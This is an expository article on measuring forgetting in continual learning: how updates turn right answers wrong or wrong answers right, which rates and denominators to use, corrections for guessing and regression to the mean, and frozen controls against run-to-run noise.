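# Measuring corruption and gain in continual learning: bounds, matched controls and confidence intervals

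## How a growing learner is tested on what it already knew

Continual learning is the part of machine learning that studies systems, called continual learners, that keep learning after their first training. van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define it as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data. The kind of data changes over time, and later learning should add to earlier learning instead of overwriting it. An update is one step of this learning, after which an evaluator can test the system again. An update can turn a wrong answer into a right one, which is a gain, or a right answer into a wrong one, which is corruption. Accuracy scores from before and after an update are not enough to measure gain and corruption separately.

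Here, "corruption" refers to damage in the learner's answers, which can occur even when the training data is clean. Elsewhere, machine-learning papers also use the word for noisy labels (training examples with wrong answers) and poisoned data (examples an attacker has planted or altered).

The best-known cause of such damage is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier skills quickly and drastically when they train on something new. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Training on a new task moves the weights towards values that suit that task, and so probably away from the values that suited the old one. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks trained on one set of data and then on another drastically forgot the first, even after a little training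 on the second. This contradicted a 1986 speculation by Hinton and colleagues that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks when the training mixes them, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. But mixing requires keeping the old data and training on it again.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sorts the remedies into replaying old examples, penalising changes to important weights, and giving new tasks new capacity. Whichever one a developer picks, how the learner grows determines what to check to see whether the remedy worked.

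### How a learner grows

The most direct way to teach a model something new is to keep training its weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on three skills in turn: science questions, software tool use, and medical reasoning. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate expert demonstrations, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began. In their own method, a version of the model that sees a demonstration in its prompt acts as teacher to a version that does not. Trained this way, the model learned each skill and maintained its performance on the others. However, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that this family of methods can cause forgetting, which is concentrated on tasks that are similar to the new one but conflict with it, and which accumulates from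 one domain to the next. A test that covers only skills very different from the new one could miss this forgetting.

A learner can also grow by addition. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, an "adapter" with few numbers to train. In *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) each new task brings its own adapter, and training changes only the newest one; the original weights and the earlier adapters stay frozen. After $t$ tasks the weights in use are

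$$W^{(t)} = W^{(0)} + \eta \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} B_\tau A_\tau ,$$

where $W^{(0)}$ is the original matrix, $B_\tau A_\tau$ the adapter for task $\tau$, and $\eta$ a scaling constant. No old part has changed, but the sum has, and the learner answers old questions with the sum. According to *Latent-LoRA* (2026), this is how frozen adapters can still do harm: when the system does not know which task a question belongs to and adds up all the adapters, irrelevant ones can degrade performance on earlier tasks. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) describes a training penalty that discourages overlap between adapters, with the explicit warning that no guarantee about the rate of forgetting follows. (In that system a final output layer, common to all tasks, also goes on training.) Nor does every update have to add a module. Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *When One Adapter Speaks for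 Many*, let a gate decide whether a new task gets a new adapter or reuses the old ones, and ended with 20 to 70% fewer active adapters at equal or better benchmark results.

Deployed chat systems mostly grow by adding to a separate store of notes. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the weights of a frontier model are frozen once it is in service, and what looks like remembering is the system consulting those notes. *DYNA* (2026), which keeps new facts in an external knowledge graph, concludes that such a design is inherently protected from catastrophic forgetting because the model never changes. This is true of the weights, but the answers also depend on the notes. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) added several kinds of memory to two unchanged language models and found that success on earlier tasks tended to fall as more notes came in. They suggest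 that new notes may overwrite or dilute useful old ones, or that the lookup returns less relevant material. On one benchmark of programming-interface calls, a memory of past workflows raised accuracy along the stream of tasks from 64.5% to 73.9%, but accuracy on separate questions that never entered the memory was 65.0% with the final memory, compared with 67.8% without any.

So an evaluator cannot infer from the design that old answers are safe, and has to put the old questions again.

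### The accuracy matrix

The standard test comes from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). A learner trains on $T$ tasks in order. After each one, the evaluator tests the learner on all $T$ tasks and records the accuracies as a row of a matrix $R$. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after the learner has finished task $i$, so column $j$ shows how accuracy on task $j$ changes over the course of training.

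The first column of the small matrix below is an example from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) by Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues. The other columns are invented, and the cells for tasks not yet learned are left out.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 0.70 | | | |
| After learning task 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | | |
| After learning task 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | |
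| After learning task 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

The average accuracy in the example is 0.70. Chaudhry and colleagues observe that this number does not show how much a learner has forgotten. A learner with 0.70 on all four tasks would have the same average as this one, which has forgotten much of the first task and does well on the last.

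Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal, that is, the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy just after the learner had learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

The differences for the first three tasks are −0.20, −0.05 and −0.05, which average −0.10. A negative average means that later learning lowered accuracy on earlier tasks overall.

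Forgetting, in the definition of Chaudhry and colleagues, starts from the best earlier accuracy instead of the diagonal:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

For the first task this is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Backward transfer gives a loss of only 0.20 because it leaves out the rise to 0.80 in between. If no accuracy in the empty cells is higher than those in the table, the average over the first three tasks is 0.13. The maximum of several test results is partly due to luck, so the measure tends to come out too high when each test is small or there are many tests.

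The choice of summary can matter a good deal. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) extended a model of brain scans from healthy ageing to neurodegeneration, then to developmental and psychiatric imaging, and lastly to tumours. They report all three summaries, with image fidelity in decibels as one of the measures used in place of accuracy. In one set-up, their method showed forgetting of 0.87 dB and backward transfer of −0.14 dB. These figures may differ because fidelity on an earlier domain rose before it fell, as in the first column above. An improvement on one domain may also have offset a loss on another in the backward transfer. This cannot happen in their forgetting score, because it cannot go below zero.

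### What an average leaves out

Every entry $R_{i,j}$ is itself an average over questions, and the same offsetting happens inside it. If a test has $N$ questions, and an update corrupts $c$ of them and gains $g$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{g-c}{N}.$$

The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between $g$ and $c$, so accuracy rises whenever gains outnumber corruptions, however many corruptions there are. Average accuracy, backward transfer and forgetting also reflect gains and corruptions only through this difference.

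In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a language model with four billion weights on 256 medical examination questions. Before and after training, they tested it on the same 512 questions from each of four unrelated tasks. Averaged over the tasks and two training runs, 3.56% of the questions went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. The model lost about 18 right answers per task, but accuracy alone would not reveal this, because the gains offset the losses and accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

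The gap can widen as training continues. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model learning from images and text by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct solution. Its accuracy on validation questions rose, then levelled off after roughly 100 training steps, but the number of questions it had once solved and now got wrong kept climbing. Any model whose answers fluctuate would probably show some of this increase, because the pool of once-solved questions can only grow. Even so, the result is a reason not to take a flat accuracy curve as a sign that nothing is changing.

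The older way to measure forgetting is to compare average scores, which treats questions as interchangeable. That is reasonable when every question tests the same skill, such as recognizing cats in pictures. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not reasonable when questions test knowledge, because knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore sort every question by whether the learner answered it correctly before and after training. Their argument for this method does not depend on large losses, and across almost 30 combinations of model and training they mostly found low to moderate forgetting, far less than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect.

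### Two hundred questions

Suppose an evaluator has a reference set, a fixed set of 200 questions with known correct answers. In the baseline run, the test before the update, the learner gets 160 right and 40 wrong. After the update, it gets 8 of those 160 wrong and 14 of those 40 right.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the baseline run | 152 | 8 | 160 |
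| Wrong in the baseline run | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

Accuracy has risen from 160 in 200 to 166 in 200, or from 80% to 83%. This rise shows only that gains outnumbered corruptions by six. It would be the same with 6 gains and no corruptions, or with 40 gains and 34 corruptions. In the second case, the learner would now get wrong more than a fifth of the questions it used to get right. An evaluator who kept only the two accuracy figures, which come from the totals at the edge of the table, could not tell these updates apart.

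Whether the developer should accept this update depends on how the system is used. If the 200 questions are interchangeable samples of one skill, there is a simple case for accepting it, since the learner now gets six more of them right. If each question tests a fact that somebody relies on, eight users will get a wrong answer where they used to get a right one, and the fourteen improvements elsewhere won't help them. Statistics can't settle how much corruption to tolerate, but the developer also needs to know whether the 8 losses and 14 gains are reliable evidence of the update's effect.

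The choice of questions is one source of uncertainty, since another 200 questions of the same kind might have produced 4 corruptions, or 13. Sampling error is the difference between the result on a sample and the result on everything the sample represents. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the result, computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

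The update may also not have caused the changes, since a learner can answer the same question differently on two occasions. To find out, the evaluator needs a control that goes through the same procedure without the thing under study. For example, in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, Jin and Li (2026) let the units of a small network divide or die during training, according to how much the rest of the network used them. Accuracy improved on the material the network was then learning. In the control, they kept the same number of deaths and divisions but picked the units at random. The improvement disappeared, so turnover alone had not produced it.

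Training also involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run, such as the starting values of new weights or the order of the examples. Running the same update with several seeds shows how far its effect depends on those choices. In one experiment by Cho and colleagues, a model learned a new task under two seeds, and its accuracy on that task rose by an average of 3.32 percentage points, with a standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an average) of 5.08. With only two runs, the usual formula for the standard error implies that one run gained about 8.4 points and the other lost about 1.8. The 8 corruptions and 14 gains in the table come from a single run.

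## What counts as corruption and what counts as gain

The example has $N=200$ questions, $c=8$ corruptions and $g=14$ gains. The learner got $A=160$ questions right in the baseline run. The update can corrupt only these questions, so they are the at-risk items.

Researchers largely agree on these counts but divide them by different numbers, so the same update can show a 4% loss in one paper and a 5% loss in another. They also give the resulting rates different names. In work on systems with a memory store, "gain" can also mean performance with the memory minus performance without it.

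### One set of counts, several rates

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers. In software engineering, a regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work, and the negative flip rate measures the same thing in a model:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{c}{N}$$

One study compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. The study assumes that the first network alone is right on half of those images and the second alone is right on the other half. If so, replacing one network with the other corrupts 5.2% of the test images and leaves accuracy unchanged.

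Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure to continual learning in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. They studied text classifiers whose developers keep all the old training data and retrain on old and new data together. This avoids the fall in accuracy that usually signals catastrophic forgetting, but some answers still change from right to wrong. They therefore measured forgetting by these negative flips. The "sample-wise forgetting" of Harmon and colleagues is the same fraction, $c/N$. Harmon and colleagues also define "sample-wise backward transfer" as $g/N$, which is never negative, unlike the backward transfer computed from an accuracy matrix.

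A rate over all items has a ceiling that depends on the baseline run. A learner that starts with 10% of the items right cannot have a negative flip rate above 10%, even if it later gets all of those items wrong. Dividing by the number of at-risk items removes this ceiling and gives the corruption rate, $c/A$, which estimates how often an item that was right becomes wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) traces a complementary measure, backward trust compatibility, to a 2020 paper by Srivastava and colleagues. It is the share of formerly right items that stay right, or one minus the corruption rate.

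| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate, or sample-wise forgetting | $c/N$ | 8/200 = 4% |
| Corruption rate | $c/A$ | 8/160 = 5% |
| Sample-wise backward transfer | $g/N$ | 14/200 = 7% |
| Gain rate | $g/(N-A)$ | 14/40 = 35% |
| Corruption-to-learning ratio | $c/g$ | 8/14 ≈ 0.57 |

The change in accuracy, $(g-c)/N$, is the sample-wise backward transfer minus the negative flip rate. Here it is 7% minus 4%, or three percentage points. This subtraction works only for rates measured over all questions. Subtracting the 5% corruption rate from the 35% gain rate gives a meaningless 30%, because those two rates are measured over different groups of questions.

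Yan and colleagues also define a relative negative flip rate to compare tests of different difficulty. It divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the new model's errors didn't depend on whether the old model got the items right. This equals the corruption rate divided by the share of items wrong after the update, which in the example is 5%/17%, or about 29%. They found a rate of 30% for two small networks trained separately on the same images.

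A corruption-to-learning ratio below 1 means that accuracy rose, but its value depends heavily on how much the learner had left to gain. Suppose an update always corrupts 5% of the at-risk items and gains 35% of the others. The ratio is then 0.14 for a learner that starts at 50% accuracy, 0.57 at 80% and 2.7 at 95%. It is 19 times as high for the strongest learner as for the weakest, even though the rates of corruption and gain are the same. The ratio is also undefined when there are no gains, and it is 1 both for one loss and one gain and for 40 losses and 40 gains. If "learning" means items from the new task instead of gains on the reference set, the ratio also depends on how many questions the evaluator wrote for each. The ratio is safe to report only alongside both counts.

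### When an average is the better measure

Harmon and colleagues argue for item-level counts on the grounds that one fact cannot replace another. Other arguments for item-level counts don't involve facts. Schumann and colleagues point out that voice assistant users notice at once when a familiar request stops working, but notice better overall accuracy only over time. Yan and colleagues add that other software may rely on a classifier's output and break when that output changes. They report that, for this reason, developers seldom update deployed classifiers.

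Both arguments assume that somebody will come back to the same item. The opening example in Yan and colleagues' paper is software that sorts a photo collection, where every new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward. If the same classifier sorted only photos it had never seen before, replacing it with the other network of equal accuracy would do no harm, because the chance of a mistake on the next photo would be the same, but a corruption count would still penalise the change. In that case the test images are only a sample of future images, and average accuracy estimates what matters.

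Random changes in answers also affect average accuracy less than they affect the corruption count. If some answers flip at random, flips from right to wrong tend to cancel flips from wrong to right in the average, but every flip from right to wrong adds to the corruption count.

The benchmarks that Harmon and colleagues use contain both items that matter individually and items that are interchangeable. Their "culture" category, which showed some of the largest losses, consists of one test on understanding sports and one on recommending films. Recommending films looks more like a skill than a list of facts, so the argument about forgotten presidents is weaker there than for a history examination. An evaluator can count items where each one matters and average within groups where they are interchangeable. Reporting each group separately still shows when a loss is concentrated in one of them.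 After instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests), Llama 3.1 8B had lost 25.3% of the culture items but 7.3% of the mathematics items, by Harmon and colleagues' measure.

### Correcting for guesses

A learner can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing it, and if it later guesses wrong, the change looks like corruption. Harmon and colleagues correct for this with a simple model in which the learner either knows the answer to a question or picks uniformly at random among its $k$ options.

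Let $\bar a$ be the accuracy. All wrong answers come from guesses, and a guess goes wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$, so the share of questions on which the learner guesses is $(1-\bar a)\,k/(k-1)$. One guess in $k$ is right, which makes the share of lucky answers

$$x = \frac{1-\bar a}{k-1}.$$

With 80% accuracy and four options, 6.7% of the answers are lucky and the learner truly knows 73.3%. That second figure is also the most it can truly forget, and Harmon and colleagues report it as a ceiling next to each result. To estimate the losses due to chance, they multiply the lucky share before the update by the error rate after it, and subtract the product from the raw figure $F=c/N$:

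$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

The correction for gains is the same product, so subtracting it from both losses and gains leaves the net change in accuracy unchanged, unless either figure reaches zero. If the 200 questions had four options each, the correction would be $0.067 \times 0.17$, or 1.1%, which would lower the losses from 4% to 2.9% and the gains from 7% to 5.9%.

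The first version of the paper by Harmon and colleagues, from October 2025, contains an error in its worked example. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, raw forgetting is 10%, and the text gives the corrected figure as "only about 6%". But the formula subtracts $0.067 \times 0.30$, or 2%, which leaves 8%. The ICLR 2026 version still gives 6%. Raw forgetting would also be 10% only if there were no gains. With gains of 3%, the same fall in accuracy would mean losses of 13%.

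A more serious problem is that the formula requires a stronger assumption than the two Harmon and colleagues state. They assume that a learner without the answer guesses uniformly, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. But the formula multiplies by the overall error rate after the update, which also assumes that the learner is as likely to be right afterwards on a question it had guessed as on any other. If the update taught the learner nothing about that question, it is still guessing, and with four options it will be wrong three times in four, whatever the overall error rate is.

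Under the know-or-guess model, an unchanged learner at 80% accuracy would still go from right to wrong on $0.067 \times 0.75$, or 5%, of the items in a second test. The formula subtracts only $0.067 \times 0.20$, or 1.3%, so the remaining 3.7% would count as true forgetting. In general, an unchanged learner shows losses of $(1-\bar a)/k$ and equal gains. On the 200 questions, this would be 10 apparent corruptions and 10 apparent gains, compared with only 8 corruptions in the example.

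Real models probably don't guess afresh each time, though. A model that favours option B without good reason may favour it again. If its guesses repeated exactly, an unchanged learner would show no losses and any correction would be too large. Harmon and colleagues' smallest total after correction was 1.3%, for a model called INTELLECT-2. If every question had four options and every guess were fresh, the know-or-guess model would predict about 3% even if training had changed nothing, so some of the guesses must have repeated. Testing the unchanged learner twice would measure the effect of guessing directly.

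Harmon and colleagues also ran a check that relies less on the guessing model. They ran each test three times and, for each pair of runs, counted only the items on which the two runs agreed with each other before training and again afterwards. Under the know-or-guess model, the unchanged learner at 80% would show losses of about 1% by this measure instead of 5%. The results correlated highly with the corrected figures across tests, and the overall trends were the same. This supports their ranking of the tests more than the exact size of any loss.

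### Losses across almost 30 kinds of training

With this correction, Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low when it is below 10% of all items, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. The ranges below cover their totals for each kind of training, excluding experiments that merged two models.

| Training | Corrected losses | Corrected gains |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
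| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

(A base model has only learned to continue text.) The results behind these totals differ widely between subjects. QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, gained 54.8% of the mathematics problems that require a written answer and lost 15.7% of the culture items.

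The choice of denominator matters here too. OpenMath2, a model trained on mathematics, had the largest total loss, 28.8%. The ceiling was 54.5%, so the model lost more than half of its prior knowledge. Its loss on mathematics problems with written answers was 1.9%, which counts as low, but the ceiling there was only 3.7%, so it lost about half of the little it could do.

### When the answer key or the format is at fault

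The correct answer to "How many member states does the European Union have?" changed from 28 to 27 at the end of January 2020. If the answer key still has 28, a learner that picks up the change appears corrupted. A learner that has not changed also appears corrupted if the evaluator changes the key between the runs before and after the update. The update did no damage in either case. Putting a date in the question ("in January 2019") solves the problem, and otherwise the evaluator should drop the item.

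Labels can change as well. Schumann and colleagues note that developers sometimes split a class into finer ones, so the old label is no longer correct. Adding new classes leaves the labels of old images unchanged but gives the classifier more ways to be wrong. When Yan and colleagues expanded a classifier from 500 classes to 1,000, the negative flip rate on images of the original classes was 8.05%. It was 3.98% in an experiment that instead doubled the number of training images per class. Losses from added classes count as corruption under the definition. An evaluator could measure how much of that corruption comes from the wider choice by restricting the new model's answers to the original 500 classes.

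Scoring programs sometimes fail to find a correct answer in a model's output. Harmon and colleagues saw models trained on code assign the correct answer to a variable and print it, and other models give a number where the test required an option letter. A length limit that cuts off an answer has a similar effect. When they used a second language model to extract the answers, the most extreme results shrank but the trends stayed the same. The second model also saw the correct answer, which may have made it lenient. Whether a format error counts as corruption depends on what the output is used for. A person reading it may not mind, but a program that requires a single letter will fail, so it makes sense to score content and format separately.

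Some outputs, such as summaries, vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. For these, Echterhoff and colleagues score each output against a reference text before and after an update, and count every fall in the score as a negative flip. A fall from 0.42 to 0.41 counts as much as one from 0.42 to 0.10, so they also report the average size of the falls. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) measures forgetting by the rise in log perplexity, which reflects how improbable the correct text is under the model. A rise in log perplexity can reveal damage before any answer changes, but it can also occur without any answer ever changing.

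Some behaviour can't be scored against a set of correct answers. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 80 billion weights with CapTrack, a set of tests organised by capability. They found that forgetting goes beyond stored knowledge, with pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour. A reference set of factual questions would not detect most of these changes.

### Lost, or only harder to bring out

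A wrong answer after an update does not prove that the knowledge has gone. Harmon and colleagues first used a plain chat prompt to test base models that had been trained further on code, and found what looked like large losses. Much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples, so they used such prompts for base models from then on. They summarise a 2024 paper by Kotha and colleagues as concluding that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt and does not erase the ability. Apparent gains need the same caution, because a model that starts to answer correctly after instruction tuning may already have had the knowledge.

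An evaluator can test for this by asking the corrupted questions again with a few examples in the prompt that show the format without giving away relevant facts. The learner will get some questions right just because it has another try, so the 26 questions it got wrong both times serve as a comparison. Suppose it now answers 5 of the 8 corrupted questions correctly, but only 4 of the 26 others. Then the learner had probably retained most of the 8 answers.

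Relearning is a stronger test, because it can bring back knowledge that no prompt brings out. The evaluator trains the learner briefly on half of the corrupted items and tests it on the other half. If the untrained half recovers too, and does so more than items the learner never knew, the update had probably blocked the knowledge and not removed it. A related measure is older than computers. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he relearned lists of syllables and recorded how much effort he saved compared with the first time:

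$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{effort to relearn}}{\text{effort to learn the first time}}$$

For a language model the effort of first learning is usually unknown, so new items of similar difficulty have to take its place.

A wrong answer to an ordinary question counts as corruption even if the weights still contain the right answer, because the user is worse off either way. Whether the knowledge remains matters for choosing a repair, since a better prompt may be enough, and for any claim that the learner has forgotten something.

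### Items that come back

An item tested more than twice can switch between right and wrong more than once. If we write 1 for right and 0 for wrong, every possible sequence of results belongs to one of seven histories.

| History | Example over five tests | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Never learned | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Learned | 0 0 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
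| Recovered | 1 0 0 1 1 | 2 |
| Learned, then lost | 0 1 1 0 0 | 2 |
| Fluctuating | 1 0 1 0 1 | 3 or more |

Comparing only the first and last tests does not distinguish an item that was lost and then recovered from one that stayed correct, or an item that was learned and then lost from one that was never learned. Comparing each test with the one just before it detects both cases, but counts a fluctuating item each time it changes. In the last row of the table, the same item contributes two corruptions and two gains.

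Every reported figure therefore has to state its baseline run. An item learned in the first update is at risk in the second, even though the learner got it wrong in the original baseline run. To judge a single update, the evaluator should use the test just before it as the baseline. For a whole series of updates, the original baseline run shows what early knowledge the learner has lost, and the seven histories show what happened along the way. Many fluctuating items suggest unstable answers more than lasting damage.

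### Losses that matter more than others

All these rates treat a wrong film title and a wrong drug dose as one corruption each. If the difference matters, the evaluator can give each item a weight $w_i$ and compute

$$\text{weighted corruption rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{corrupted}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{at risk}} w_i}.$$

Suppose 10 of the 160 at-risk questions concern drug doses and have a weight of 20, while the other 150 have a weight of 1. If the learner corrupts 8 questions, the weighted rate is 8/350, or 2.3%, when none of them concerns a drug dose, and 27/350, or 7.7%, when one does. Because the result depends so strongly on the weights, the evaluator needs to choose them before seeing which questions the learner lost.

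A change from one wrong answer to another can also matter. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes, so they propose a wider rate that includes these changes. If 10 of the 26 questions that were wrong both times had received a new wrong answer, this rate would be 18/200, or 9%, instead of 4%. But it counts a learner that used to reply "I don't know" and now invents a drug dose the same as one that has changed in the opposite direction, even though the first has become more dangerous and the second safer. For questions like these, a list of the individual changes is more useful than any rate.

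## Apparent corruption in a learner that has not changed

Suppose a learner answers the same 100 questions twice, with no update in between. Each question has a solve rate of 0.8, meaning the learner gets it right 80% of the time over many attempts. On the first run, the learner gets about 80 questions right and 20 wrong. If the second run is independent of the first, the learner gets about 16 of the 80 wrong and about 16 of the 20 right. Comparing the two runs therefore shows about 16 corruptions and 16 gains, with a corruption rate of about 20%, even though the learner has not changed.

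An item with solve rate $p$ goes from right to wrong with probability $p(1-p)$, and from wrong to right with the same probability. Over $N$ items, the expected losses and gains of an unchanged learner are therefore equal:

$$E[c]=E[g]=\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)=N\left[\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathrm{Var}(p)\right]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average solve rate and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much solve rates differ between items. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how many items will seem to change. A learner that always solves 80 of the questions and never solves the other 20 also has 80% accuracy, but shows no corruption on a second run. The know-or-guess model behind the correction by Harmon and colleagues lies between these extremes.

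This is an example of regression to the mean. Cases selected for doing well on a noisy measurement tend to do less well the next time, because some of them were lucky. The at-risk items are selected this way. The learner got all of them right in the baseline run, some by luck, so their accuracy starts at 100% and can fall but not rise.

The effect is easiest to miss when an evaluator builds the whole reference set from questions the learner once got right. In the example above, accuracy on such a set would drop from 100% to 80%, with no gains to offset the losses. Using one run to choose the questions and a fresh run as the baseline removes the apparent drop, since accuracy then stays at about 80%, but 16% of the questions still go from right to wrong.

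### The best of several tests

Luck can inflate the forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues, which subtracts the final accuracy from the best earlier accuracy. Suppose a learner is equally good at ten earlier checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) and at the final test, and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 2 percentage points. The expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best earlier accuracy is expected to be about 3 points too high. The final accuracy has no such bias, so a learner that has forgotten nothing appears, on average, to have forgotten about 3 points.

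Accuracy measured on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 points when each question has a solve rate of 0.8. Only noise that varies from test to test matters here. If every checkpoint answers the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all the accuracies together, and this effect cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from another.

The bias grows with the number of earlier tests, from 1.1 points with two to 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten. In a sequence of eleven tasks, the learner is tested on the first task ten times before the final test, but on the tenth task only once. A learner that forgot nothing would therefore seem to have lost 3.1 points on the first task, 1.1 on the ninth and none on the tenth, as if it had forgotten more of the older tasks.

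Counts of items that were "once solved and now wrong", such as the one Qin and colleagues tracked, grow for a similar reason. An item with a solve rate of 0.2 has a 16% chance of being counted after one earlier test and a 71% chance after ten. An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the earlier checkpoint in advance, as in backward transfer, or can calculate the same measure for an unchanged learner tested the same number of times.

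### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. When the temperature is above zero, the model draws the next token at random, weighted by probability, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At zero it takes the most likely token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

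In practice, a model that has not changed can give different outputs for the same prompt. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the shape of the batch affects the order of addition. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. Every later token is then generated from different preceding text.

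*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often a model's output changes when it gets exactly the same prompt again at temperature zero. The output differed about a quarter of the time for gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial model, and less than a tenth of the time for llama3.1-8b. Different wording can still contain the same answer, so these figures don't measure how often a right answer turned wrong. However, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Atil and colleagues found double-digit percentage swings in accuracy between repeated runs at temperature zero.

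In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers were also less affected, because they contain fewer tokens at which the text can diverge. Other things being equal, a reference set of one-letter answers should therefore be more stable than one of long calculations.

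*Stochastic CHAOS* also describes software that produces identical outputs whatever the batch. With this software, an unchanged learner would show no corruption, but some of its answers would still win by only a small margin in score. An update that barely alters the scores could flip those answers, and a test that counts single answers would record every flip to a wrong answer as corruption.

Zhou, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Perturbing to Preserve*, counted images that a classifier got right at one point in training and wrong 50 or 100 steps later. The rate of these losses stayed above zero throughout and often jumped soon after new data arrived. They found the losses near the classifier's decision boundaries, where a small change in the weights can change its answer. Retesting an unchanged classifier would probably reveal few such flips, since it normally gives the same image the same label.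 Training causes the flips, but an image that flips this easily may also flip back.

### Testing a frozen copy

To measure directly how much corruption a test creates by itself, an evaluator can give the same test to a learner that hasn't changed, called a frozen control. The corruption and gain that the control appears to show are the noise floor. The evaluator can attribute only corruption and gain above that floor to the update.

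The evaluator has to test the control and the updated learner with the same questions, prompts, number of attempts and software. Server load affects batching, so it helps to mix requests to the two versions instead of testing them at different times. If the learner keeps notes, the evaluator also has to freeze a copy of the notes and make sure that the test questions don't add to them.

The grader must also stay the same. When another language model marks the answers, replacing it with a newer version can change the scores of identical answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined three such replacements. One new grader was more lenient than its predecessor, and another gave 93% of 300 objects the same score. If the frozen copy and the updated learner have different graders, the evaluator can't tell a change in the learner from a change in the marking.

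Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used a frozen control in a study of self-training, in which a model learns from solutions it has written itself. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, in three rounds of 256 mathematics problems each, using LoRA adapters. One method, called STaR, kept the model's solutions that reached the correct answer. Another kept those that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. (They also trained other versions for comparison.)

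The experiment used three reference sets: 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, 60 from the AIME mathematics competition, and 1,163 of borderline difficulty for the model. Before training and after each round, the model attempted every problem 128 times at temperature 0.8 and once at temperature zero.

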